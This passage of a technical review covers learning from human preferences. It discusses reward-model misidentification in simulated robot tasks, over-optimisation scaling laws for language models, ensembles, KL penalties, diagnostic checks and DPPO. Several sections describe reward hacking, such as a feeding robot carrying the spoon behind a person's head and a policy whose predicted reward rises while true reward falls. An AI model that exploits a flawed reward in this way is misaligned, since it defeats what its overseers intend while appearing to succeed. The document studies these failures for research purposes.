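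### Features that accompany good behaviour

A reward model can also fail by rewarding something that merely tends to occur alongside good behaviour. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this with simulated robot arms that had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. The reward models learned from 52,326 error-free comparisons, and their inputs contained all the information needed to work out the true reward. They predicted between 93 and 98 per cent of unseen labels correctly.

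The team then trained one policy on each learned reward and another on the true reward, and scored both policies with both rewards.

| Task | Policy trained on | Predicted return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Learned reward | 45 | −43 | 10% |
| Reaching | True reward | 3 | −6 | 83% |
| Feeding | Learned reward | 277 | −27 | 60% |
| Feeding | True reward | 124 | 129 | 99% |
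| Scratching | Learned reward | 17 | −47 | 1% |
| Scratching | True reward | 10 | 248 | 97% |

In all three tasks, the reward model scores the worse policy above the better one. The reinforcement learning algorithm therefore optimized the reward it was given, and the error is in the reward model.

The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin very fast. In the recordings, speed was weakly correlated with reward, so the reward model learned a small positive weight for speed. Suppose the weight is 0.01 and recorded speeds go up to 5. Speed then adds at most 0.05 to the reward for a step, too little to change many predictions. A policy that spins the arm at a speed of 200 gets 2 per step from speed, which can outweigh everything else the model has learned.

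In the feeding task, nearly all the recordings showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face, where moving it toward the back of the head always brings it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

The 52,326 comparisons came from only 324 recordings, paired in every possible way, so they were less varied than their number suggests. Comparing the same recordings again could not have trained the reward model to penalize a spoon behind the head.

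Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching arm's performance. It did not help with feeding, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs. For scratching, more labels, a larger network and fewer irrelevant inputs all failed to help. Performance rose sharply only with an added input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch, and providing that input is already much of the work of writing a reward by hand.

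Missing inputs to the reward model also caused failures. When Tien's team hid the information about the food from the reward model, the feeding robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97 to 4 per cent. A policy trained on the true reward without the same information succeeded 99 per cent of the time, so the policy itself did not need the information that the reward model lacked.

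A scripted teacher whose errors followed the Bradley-Terry model mislabelled less than 3 per cent of the pairs, but the resulting policies did far worse than those trained on error-free labels.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of failure *reward confusion*. A policy trained on a correct reward can fail in a way that looks very similar. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, and agents can learn to run right instead of to get the coin. A policy that pursues the wrong goal therefore doesn't prove that the reward model is faulty.

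### Over-optimisation in language models

Human labels are too expensive for measuring over-optimisation precisely, so Gao's team used a reward model with six billion parameters as the true reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those pairs. The team then optimised against the smaller models, using best-of-N selection or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the true reward.

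The true reward first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that these formulas fitted the gain:

best-of-N: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

α describes how fast the reward rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. The team proposed the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

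Independent, normally distributed errors in the reward model could not have caused the fall in true reward. Gao's team attribute most of it to answers unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the labelled pairs, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length stops helping.

Reward models were more robust when they were larger or trained on more labels, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Tien's team had found no consistent benefit from larger networks, possibly because their models were trained from scratch on only a few hundred recordings, while Gao's had already learned a great deal from text.

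A larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between predicted and true reward. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and they warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the formulas may not hold for more capable models. The experiments also leave out the difference between the large reward model and what people actually want.

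Later work has mostly extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits models trained on preferences without a separate reward model. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the results but did not stop over-optimisation.

Gao's team found no simple rule for how α and β depend on the number of labels, a gap that the 2026 curve by Aouad and colleagues partly fills. The limit they proved is also consistent with the initial rise, because it grows with the square root of the KL divergence, so quadrupling the divergence at most doubles the possible gain.

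They obtained nearly the same curve when they replaced best-of-N with an idealised form of KL-penalised training, which gives more weight to answers with high predicted reward. However, they reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy. They fitted their curve to the peaks, so it does not predict how quickly performance falls when optimisation continues past them.

### Labelling throughout training

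Continued labelling deals with exploitation most directly, because it collects labels on the behaviour that the policy has moved to. The Atari results support it, and Gao's team estimated its benefit for language models. If training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, their formula predicts an additional gain of

β × d × ln k

At the distance where true reward would peak with one round, two rounds would give 69 per cent more true reward than one, and four rounds would give 139 per cent more than one. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The team tested neither assumption. New rounds would not reduce the part of the error that acts like independent noise.

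Tien's team found a case where continued labelling was not enough. After each round of training, they recorded ten new attempts by the latest policy and compared them with one another and with the original recordings. Over 50 rounds, this adds more than 22,000 labels even with their smallest dataset. The reward model still predicted labels well, and the policy still performed poorly. The experiment, which they describe as preliminary, does not show why the new labels were not enough. Each round only adjusted the existing reward model, which may have made its early mistakes hard to undo.

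This approach needs a teacher available throughout, and the policy must carry out the bad behaviour before anyone can mark it down. That is acceptable in a simulator but may not be near a patient's face. A teacher can also correct only what looks wrong, so if the gripper merely appears to be holding the object, new labels will reinforce that behaviour.

### Pessimistic and optimistic ensembles

Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models can give warning of unfamiliar behaviour. A *pessimistic* score subtracts it:

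score = average prediction − β × standard deviation of the predictions

In the earlier example, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.22, so the pessimistic score for β = 1 is 0.18. RUNE's exploration bonus would instead raise the reward to 0.62.

Aouad and colleagues cite a proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough. They also cite experiments in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation in language models. According to the title of one of these studies, by Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

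This is probably because the networks share mistakes. If the spoon approaches from the front in every feeding recording, all three networks may reward moving it backwards, so there is no disagreement to subtract from the reward. Pessimism also takes extra computation and discourages behaviour that is new but good.

Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, used an ensemble of five reward models to teach a small drone to fly continuous vertical loops. Their method, REC, takes the ensemble's confidence into account when it fits the rewards. It replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with

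P(A preferred) = Φ(gap between the average totals / combined standard deviation)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gap is 0.5 and the combined standard deviation is also 0.5, the predicted probability is 84 per cent. If the standard deviation is 2, it is only 60 per cent.

However, REC is optimistic like RUNE when it trains the policy. It adds a random bonus that averages about 0.8 times the standard deviation. REC also resets the reward model that did worst on the newest labels before each update of the reward models.

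With 1,000 scripted labels, REC reached 88 per cent of the score of a policy trained on a hand-written reward, while a PPO version of Christiano's system reached 55 per cent. The table shows the results as the researchers added each component.

| Version | Drone | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with learned reward | 239 | 719 |
| With the confidence-based formula | 281 | 778 |
| With the exploration bonus as well | 154 | 829 |
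| With resetting as well (REC) | 382 | 815 |
| PPO with the hand-written reward | 432 | 931 |

The bonus helped Walker but seemed to hurt the drone until Merk and colleagues added resetting. None of the drone comparisons is secure, because each version had only three runs and the standard deviations ranged from 81 to 191. They did not test resetting without the bonus, so the effect of resetting alone is unknown. The scores are the best each version reached at any point in training, so they don't show any later decline from over-optimisation.

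Optimism makes sense here because labelling continued throughout. If the bonus leads the drone to behave in ways that the reward models overrate, the next labels can correct the models. In offline training, no new labels would correct them, and the same bonus would push the policy towards behaviour whose predicted rewards are least reliable.

REC also worked with human labels, and the resulting policy flew the loops on a real drone. The annotator, who had designed the hand-written reward, agreed with it on only 61 per cent of the pairs where they had a preference. The 88 per cent therefore measures success on a reward that its own designer often disagreed with.

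### The limits of the KL penalty

The KL penalty keeps a language model close to its starting point, and it needs only one reward model and no further labels. In Gao's experiments, however, the true reward at a given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made training settle earlier, which had much the same effect as stopping it early. Gao's team warns that this result may depend on their training settings.

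In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue that whether a KL penalty can guarantee a good outcome depends on how rare extreme errors are in the reward model. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Suppose that errors sometimes produce huge scores, and that the chance of a score above t is 1/t². A score above 1,000 then occurs once in a million answers. A policy that gives such answers 1 per cent of the time raises its average score by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. Scores above a million are rarer still, but a policy that produces them just once in 100,000 answers gets the same gain with a KL divergence of only 0.00015. Nearly all its answers are unchanged, so their true quality hardly improves, while the predicted reward can grow without limit even as the KL divergence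 stays close to zero.

Statisticians call such a distribution *heavy-tailed*. In a light-tailed distribution, extreme values are much rarer. For example, if the scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a policy would need a KL divergence of about 5,000 to score above 1,000 on 1 per cent of its answers. Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the penalty leads to ever higher true reward if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality is light-tailed with no upper limit.

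In tests, two open reward models for language had mostly light tails. Even a deliberate search for token sequences with high scores found little. Using the highest-scoring sequence from that search in 1 per cent of answers would have raised the average score by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. Reward models have changed since then, but a bounded reward would rule out this failure in any case. Even if a bad policy exists, training may not find it.

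The assumption that errors are independent is less plausible than the assumption that they are light-tailed. An error that grows with the length of the answer, for example, depends on the answer. The fall in true reward that Gao's team measured is also hard to explain if errors are both light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot account for the success of RLHF so far.

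Results with robots are no better. Tien's team penalised the policy for departing from the recorded behaviour, using a separate network to estimate the KL divergence. The policy failed at every penalty strength they tried, and it appeared to exploit this network's errors as well as the reward model's. They trained the network beforehand and never updated it, so the experiment is better evidence about estimated penalties than about exact ones.

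Xu and colleagues used a KL penalty on the offline robot datasets described earlier. The penalty raised the average score only from 58 to 59, where 100 is expert behaviour. Plain imitation averaged 49.

### Staying close to recorded actions

Xu's team got better results from a fixed limit. A large enough predicted reward can outweigh a KL penalty, but no reward can buy an action outside a fixed limit. Their method, PRC, works in three steps:

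1. It trains a network to imitate the recordings, which gives one typical action for each state.
2. It allows the policy to change each number in that action, such as the torque at one of Hopper's hinges, by at most a set amount r.
3. It runs PPO or SAC on the learned reward within those limits.

PRC produced the average of 74 mentioned earlier, compared with 59 for the KL penalty. It stayed close to the recorded actions but could still perform much better than a policy that simply imitated them. On one Walker dataset, plain imitation scored 12, the KL penalty 45 and PRC 88. On a similar Hopper dataset, however, PRC scored 47 and the KL penalty 53. In the training runs that Xu's team plotted, predicted and true performance rose together with PRC, but sometimes moved in opposite directions with a KL penalty or no constraint.

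The scores are for the best policy found during training, so they may understate how badly the unconstrained versions performed by the end. PRC might also behave differently with a few hundred human labels instead of a million scripted ones.

The method needs recordings that already contain actions close to good ones, and someone must choose r. If r is too small, the policy can barely improve on imitation, and if it is too large, the policy is no longer protected. Limiting actions does not directly limit the states a robot can reach. Over hundreds of steps, small changes in torque can add up to a posture that appears in no recording, and the reward model's score for that posture may be badly wrong. Kwa and colleagues cite Laidlaw and colleagues, who found the same weakness in KL penalties on actions and proposed penalising unfamiliar states instead.

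## Checking the reward model and finding the faulty step

Researchers cannot tell from a policy's poor score which part of the pipeline failed. Ibarz and colleagues distinguish four possible causes. The reward model may not fit the labels, or the agent may fail to maximise the learned reward. When people provide the labels, some may be wrong, or the teacher may want something other than what the benchmark rewards. If the task has a ground-truth reward, researchers can test for each cause.

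| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model does not fit the labels | Compare its loss with the lowest loss the labels allow | The loss stays well above the minimum |
| Agent does not maximise the reward | Train the same agent on the true reward | The agent fails again |
| Labels are mistaken | Add errors to a scripted teacher's labels at the human rate | Scripted labels now work as badly as human ones |
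| Teacher wants something else | Plot learned reward against true reward for both kinds of label | Only human labels give a poor match, and mistakes do not explain it |

### Comparing the loss with its minimum

A tie has a loss of at least 0.69, so the lowest possible average loss is 0.69 times the share of ties, which is the average *entropy* of the labels. In the Atari experiments, the loss came close to this minimum in BeamRider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Hero, Q\*bert and Seaquest, it was 50 to 100 per cent higher than the minimum.

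When ties are rare, a good reward model can look bad by this measure. Ibarz's team trained with the corrected probability 0.9 × P + 0.05, so even a confident, correct prediction had a loss of 0.05. If 10 per cent of the labels are ties, the lowest possible loss with the correction is 0.115, which is 67 per cent higher than the entropy of 0.069.

When ties are common, a useless reward model can have a loss close to the minimum. If 90 per cent of the labels are ties, the minimum loss is 0.62, and a reward model that gives every state the same reward has a loss of 0.69, only 11 per cent higher. Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye have a high proportion of ties, so their low ratios of loss to minimum loss are weak evidence of a good fit. The loss on pairs with a clear preference is more informative.

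A reward model can also reach a low training loss by memorising labels, so its loss on held-back labels needs the same check. If the teacher is inconsistent, the lowest achievable loss is higher than the ties alone imply. For a teacher who picks the better clip 73 per cent of the time, no model can achieve an average loss below 0.58 on held-back labels. With only one label per pair, it is hard to tell this inconsistency from a poor fit.

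### Training the same agent on the true reward

If the agent also fails with the true reward, better labels are unlikely to help, and the problem probably lies in exploration or the training settings. For a fair test, only the reward should change. In Ibarz's Seaquest comparison, part of the performance gap may come from the missing end-of-game signal rather than from the reward model.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* contains a cleaner test. The researchers first trained an agent, without rewards, to follow tasks described by lists of numbers. They calculated each list by averaging the features of recorded states and actions, weighted by their rewards. Replacing the true rewards with learned ones changed only the list, and the policy needed no further training. The lower returns on the running and flipping tasks therefore came from the learned rewards.

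Researchers can also use the learned reward to score two finished policies, one trained on it and one trained on the true reward. If the policy trained on the true reward gets the higher predicted return, the other policy has missed behaviour that scores higher under the learned reward. If the policy trained on the true reward performs better but gets the lower predicted return, the reward model is wrong, as it was in Tien's robot tasks.

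### Separating mistakes from different goals

Human labels can produce worse results than scripted labels because the labelers make mistakes, have different goals, or both. Ibarz's team tested the effect of mistakes by reversing some of the scripted labels, and found that mistakes explain little of the shortfall in Breakout and Pong.

This method cannot fully separate the two causes, because some labels counted as mistakes may be deliberate, and real mistakes may follow a pattern. A more direct check is to show teachers some of the contradictory pairs again and ask for their reasons. A teacher who pressed the wrong key will probably change the answer, while one with a different goal will probably repeat it.

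### Plotting learned reward against true reward

To compare the learned reward with the true reward, Ibarz's team froze the policy and the reward model after a successful run. They let the policy play, added up both rewards over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps, and plotted the two sums against each other, with one point per stretch. If the learned reward matches the true reward apart from its scale and zero point, all the points lie on a straight line.

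Using two lengths helps separate timing errors from larger errors. Suppose the reward model gives its reward ten steps before the player scores. Many 25-step stretches will contain only one of the two events, so the points will scatter. Nearly all 1,000-step stretches will contain both or neither, so the points will lie close to a line. Bad timing can still matter, because an agent might learn to repeat the moment before scoring without ever scoring. Ibarz and colleagues say that poor alignment over short stretches lets agents exploit a reward model in some games.

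With scripted labels, the two rewards generally matched well. With human labels, they matched well in Enduro but not in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge or Pong. In Hero, as in Q\*bert, the match was weaker over 25 steps than over 1,000.

A plot covers only the behaviour of the policy that produced it, so it can miss errors like those that new agents exploited in Ibarz's frozen reward models. A stricter check would also plot behaviour from untrained, half-trained and independently trained policies. Even then, if the stretches of behaviour are all the same length, the plot cannot show that the zero point is wrong, because adding a constant to every reward moves all the points by the same amount.

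In *Rewarding DINO* (2026), a model that predicts robot rewards from images was much worse at putting consecutive moments in order when the robot acted at random than when it acted expertly. Rewards stay low during random behaviour, so the differences between moments are small. Online training usually starts from random behaviour, so this weakness could hold back learning from the beginning.

### When there is no true reward

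Most tasks that call for human preferences have no true reward to plot. An and colleagues point out that people label preferences but not the underlying rewards. Researchers can still compare the loss on training and held-out labels, and estimate the teacher's consistency by asking about some pairs twice.

To find the faulty step, developers can use the reward model to predict the return of a good demonstration and compare it with the policy's predicted return. If the demonstration's return is higher, the agent has not found the best behaviour under the learned reward. If it is lower but people prefer the demonstration, the reward model is wrong. New labels on the policy's latest behaviour also help, because they test the reward model on the behaviour it is now scoring.

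It is harder to test whether the teacher wants the right thing, because there is no benchmark. The designer can ask the system's future users to judge the finished policy. If they dislike behaviour that the labellers preferred, the instructions or the choice of labellers may be at fault, even if the reward model fits the labellers' preferences well.

### What held-out accuracy leaves out

The most common check is accuracy on held-out labels, which is the share of unseen pairs where the reward model gives the preferred option the higher score. Mistakes in these labels limit the result. If a share e of them is wrong at random, and the reward model ranks a share a of the pairs correctly, then

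measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

If 25 per cent of the test labels are wrong, a perfect reward model scores 75 per cent, and one that is 90 per cent accurate scores 70 per cent. The errors halve the difference between the two models from ten points to five, which is easy to miss with a small test set. Christiano's team held back about 260 of their 700 robot labels, and at 70 per cent accuracy the standard error for a set of that size is nearly three points.

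If the error rate is known, the formula gives the true accuracy:

a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

This works only for random errors. If teachers consistently prefer longer answers, for example, a reward model that learns this habit can score above 75 per cent by reproducing their mistakes.

Accuracy also depends on the pairs in the test. Tien's reward models were highly accurate on ordinary recordings, but the test pairs did not include the strange behaviour that the policies later learned. Accuracy does not measure the sizes of the rewards, which can determine whether the policy learns at all.

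### Why a more accurate reward model can work worse

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of *reward variance*, which measures how much a reward model's scores vary across the answers a policy is likely to give. The table compares two reward models for a language model that gives a bad, a medium and a good answer equally often.

| | Bad | Medium | Good | Pairs in the right order | Variance |
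|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 |
| Reward model B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 2 of 3 | 0.2 |

Reward model A ranks everything correctly, but the good answer's advantage over the average is only 0.01, so training hardly makes it more likely. With B, the advantage is 0.27, and training quickly moves the policy away from the bad answer, although it will eventually favour the medium one. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

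1 / variance^(1/3)

when other conditions are the same. B's variance is about 3,000 times A's, so this minimum time is about 14 times longer for A.

The team tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a large reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's answers and answers from other models, and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between answers' true rewards without changing their order. They normalised all the reward models to a common scale. The table shows three of the six and the true reward.

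| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained only on other answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward with shrunken gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model with shrunken gaps improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. One of the learned rewards worked better than the true reward for the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts). After one epoch, improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and overall accuracy.

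These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the team designed to be accurate but slow to learn from, so they don't show that accuracy is usually harmful. With longer training, the improvement from inaccurate reward models levelled off sooner, and these models could make the policy worse. The team also trained the policies with RLOO, which is similar to GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. That division would enlarge A's small gaps.

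Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. When Razin's team trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from one language model to another. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in predicted reward, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise to match.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some reward errors can speed up learning. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1 per cent, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20 per cent, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. In a simple policy with a separate setting for each answer, training changes each setting in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. This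 product is 0.016 for the best answer and 0.28 for the mediocre one, so the policy first moves towards the mediocre answer and can stay there for a long time. Wrongly giving the mediocre answer a reward of −1 removes this obstacle, although an accuracy test would count it as a failure.

### How well benchmarks predict the trained policy

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with good and bad answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts. In most of its categories, the reward model must score the correct answer higher than three wrong ones, so random guessing would get 25 per cent.

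Several studies have compared reward models' benchmark results with the performance of policies trained on them. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared a general multilingual benchmark, M-RewardBench, with its own benchmark, CARE. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. They measured how often the choice was right and how often both the choice and the reasons were. The table also includes Shang's results.

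| Study | Measure | Reward models | How the reward was used | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 | 113 | Picking the best of 16 answers | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 | 17 | PPO | Rough guide at the low end only |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* | M-RewardBench | 17 | GRPO | Below 0.32 |
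| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* | CARE | 17 | GRPO | Above 0.77 |
| Shang and colleagues | Accuracy on training prompts | 13 | RLOO | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| Lai and colleagues | Right choice, three benchmarks | Under ten | Reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Lai and colleagues | Right choice and reasons | Under ten | Reinforcement learning | 0.92 to 0.96 |

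Benchmarks predict best-of-N results much better than they predict reinforcement learning results. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores, and it changes the answers that the reward model scores.

In PPO experiments by Malik's team, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Policy performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy started from different language models, or when their training prompts differed. The team concludes that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for training a good policy, and advises developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

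In an extreme case that Lai's team found, two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, scored within a point of each other on all three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its predicted reward rose. On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59 per cent of its correct choices, compared with 40 per cent for Qwen3-14B. For example, RRM-32B preferred a sympathetic answer because of its bullet points.

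The very high correlations for the soundness of reasons need confirmation, because they come from a handful of related reward models, some of which the team had trained to give better reasons. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them. The CARE result supports the simpler conclusion that a benchmark should resemble the intended task. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that its benchmark, designed for individual users' preferences, predicts policy quality better than other benchmarks.

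### Good policies from wrong rewards

A good policy does not prove that the reward model is good either. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 offline agents, many of them on rewards that were deliberately set to zero, replaced with random numbers, or reversed in sign. On several Hopper and Walker datasets, agents trained on these wrong rewards still performed well, and some did better than agents trained on the true reward.

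The explanation involves both the algorithms and the data. Offline algorithms are cautious, so they treat situations that the recordings do not cover as bad. A Hopper recording normally ends when the robot falls, so the data do not show what happens afterwards, and the agent learns to stay upright even if every reward is zero. In many of these datasets, longer recordings also have higher returns, so staying upright leads to a good score. Li's team call the tendency to stay within the recorded behaviour a *survival instinct*.

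The effect was weaker where the recordings contained many different ways to stay upright. On HalfCheetah, a running robot whose recordings all last 1,000 steps, agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than plain imitation.

As a control, the team recommends training the same algorithm on wrong rewards too. They estimate how much the dataset helps with

data bias = best return / (best return − lowest return with a wrong reward)

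If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three wrong rewards still leads to 80, the bias is 5. If that reward leads to only 20, the bias is 1.25. A learned reward that leads to a return of 85 would be unimpressive in the first case but good evidence of successful reward learning in the second.

This matters for preference-based methods because many of their offline experiments, including those in *Preference Transformer*, use Hopper and Walker. Measuring how much of the score came from the recordings requires a run with wrong rewards.

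### Diagnosing a failed run in Montezuma's Revenge

Ibarz's agent did badly in Montezuma's Revenge when it learned from human labels, even though it had expert demonstrations. The published results are enough to explain most of the failure.

1. **Fit to the labels.** The training loss was close to the minimum, which proves little in a game with so many ties. The next check would be the loss on held-back pairs with a clear preference.
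2. **The agent.** The same algorithm scored 4,640 with the true reward and 3,000 with a reward learned from scripted and automatic labels. Both are far below the expert's 33,220, so the agent has limits of its own, but they do not explain why human labels worked so much worse than scripted ones.
3. **The learned reward.** The reward learned from scripted labels matched the game score reasonably well, and the one learned from human labels did not. This points to the labels. However, the scripted version also had automatic labels that preferred the expert's clips, which helped in this game, so the plots may exaggerate the harm done by the human teacher.
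4. **Mistakes.** Reversing 5 to 10 per cent of the scripted labels, without the automatic ones, significantly reduced the score. Ordinary mistakes therefore explain part of the failure.
5. **Different goals.** The human teacher punished deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. Mistakes spread evenly over all pairs would not be expected to produce such a consistent dislike of deaths.

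The human labels therefore seem to have failed because the labellers made mistakes and had a different goal. Researchers could find out how much each contributed by training an agent with a scripted teacher that punishes deaths but makes no mistakes. If that agent also became passive, the penalty alone would be enough to cause the problem, and contractors would need clearer instructions about deaths. If it played well, the labelling budget would be better spent on having a second person check the few labels that express a clear preference.

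## Learning from preferences without a separate reward model

Because accurate reward models are hard to get, one option is to do without them. An and colleagues argue for this on the grounds that a preference label is a direct example of what a preference predictor should output, so the predictor can be trained with ordinary supervised learning. No label gives the reward of a single step, so training a reward model requires assuming a rule for how people turn rewards into choices, which people may not follow.

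Labels supervise preferences more directly than they supervise rewards, but a preference predictor trained on a few hundred labels can also be wrong about new pairs, and the policy still has to learn from its predictions. Only experiments can show whether the resulting policy is better.

### How DPPO works

An's method, direct preference-based policy optimisation (DPPO), learns offline from a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one. (The language-model method called DPPO in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is unrelated.)

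1. **Train a preference predictor.** A network reads two whole segments and outputs the probability that the teacher prefers the first. It never assigns a reward to a step.
2. **Label the other recordings.** The predictor judges pairs of unlabelled segments. Any probability above 50 per cent counts as a clear preference.
3. **Measure distances.** For each step of a segment, the method compares the recorded action with the one the policy would take in the same state. The average difference is the distance between the policy and the segment.
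4. **Train the policy.** Training moves the policy closer to preferred segments than to rejected ones.

The predictor's loss is the usual cross-entropy plus a smoothness term, the penalty for nearly identical segments mentioned earlier:

penalty = ν × (P − 0.5)²

Both segments are 100 steps long, and the shift between them is random, with a standard deviation of 20 steps. With ν = 1, as in the experiments, the penalty for such a pair is 0.16 for a prediction of 0.9 and 0.01 for a prediction of 0.6.

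The distance in the third step is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. If the policy would set Hopper's torques to (0.5, 0, 0) and the recorded action was (0.1, 0.3, 0), the distance for that step is 0.5. Writing d₁ for the distance to the preferred segment and d₂ for the distance to the rejected one, the policy maximises

score = ln( exp(−d₁) / (exp(−d₁) + exp(−λ × d₂)) )

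This is the Bradley-Terry formula with closeness to the policy in place of summed reward. With λ = 1, distances of 0.5 and 1.0 get the same score as distances of 1.5 and 2.0, so the policy could drift away from both segments without lowering its score. With λ = 0.5, the same drift lowers the score from −0.69 to −0.97, which keeps the policy near the preferred segment. With λ = 0, the rejected segment would drop out of the formula, and the policy would just imitate the preferred segments.

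DPPO therefore needs no critic and never searches for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward. But it can only learn which recorded actions to copy and which to avoid, so it depends on recordings that contain good actions.

### DPPO's results with human labels

An's team used 100 to 500 human labels per dataset to compare DPPO with Preference Transformer, the two-step method that weights the steps of a clip. They trained Preference Transformer's policies with either IQL or CQL. On the scale below, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour.

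| Tasks | DPPO | Two-step, IQL | Two-step, CQL | True reward, IQL | True reward, CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (six datasets) | 78.8 | 67.8 | 62.2 | 82.7 | 85.1 |
| Robot hand with a pen (two) | 75.7 | 48.0 | 25.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 |
| Kitchen tasks (two) | 51.0 | 44.1 | 13.2 | 54.7 | 11.8 |

DPPO has the best average of the preference-based methods in all three groups, and on the robot hand it also beats methods that use the true reward. An and colleagues suggest that critics perform poorly with the hand's 24-dimensional actions.

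The hand result is odd, though, because 55 to 60 per cent of those human labels contradict the true reward, so a policy that followed them should not score well on that reward. More likely, DPPO did well because it stays close to recorded actions, some of which came from human demonstrations. A run that imitated all the recordings and ignored the labels would test this. The paper's imitation baseline copied only the 10 per cent of recordings that Preference Transformer scored highest, and averaged 28.

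On the kitchen tasks, the smoothness term accounts for most of DPPO's lead. Adding it to the two-step method with IQL raised the average score from 44.1 to 49.4, compared with DPPO's 51.0. On the robot hand tasks, it raised the average only from 48.0 to 51.8. Some of DPPO's benefit therefore comes from making better use of unlabelled recordings, which a method with a reward model can also do.

One failure does fit An's argument. With 200 labels on a Hopper dataset, the two-step method learned to stand still.

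The team left out AntMaze, where Preference Transformer had made its largest gain, because they found a bug in it. The recordings come from robots heading for random goals, but the test always uses the same goal. When they made the test goals random too, IQL's average score with the true reward across four datasets from two mazes fell from 61 to 7. AntMaze scores are therefore a poor measure of how well any method learns the task in the recordings.

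An's team also fine-tuned a small language model. People preferred its answers to the original model's on 69.7 per cent of 300 prompts, compared with 66.7 per cent for a model trained with PPO using the same preference predictor. A three-point difference on 300 prompts could easily be due to chance.

### The reward hidden in DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) has a similar name but works differently. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the best policy under a KL penalty, which has the form given earlier:

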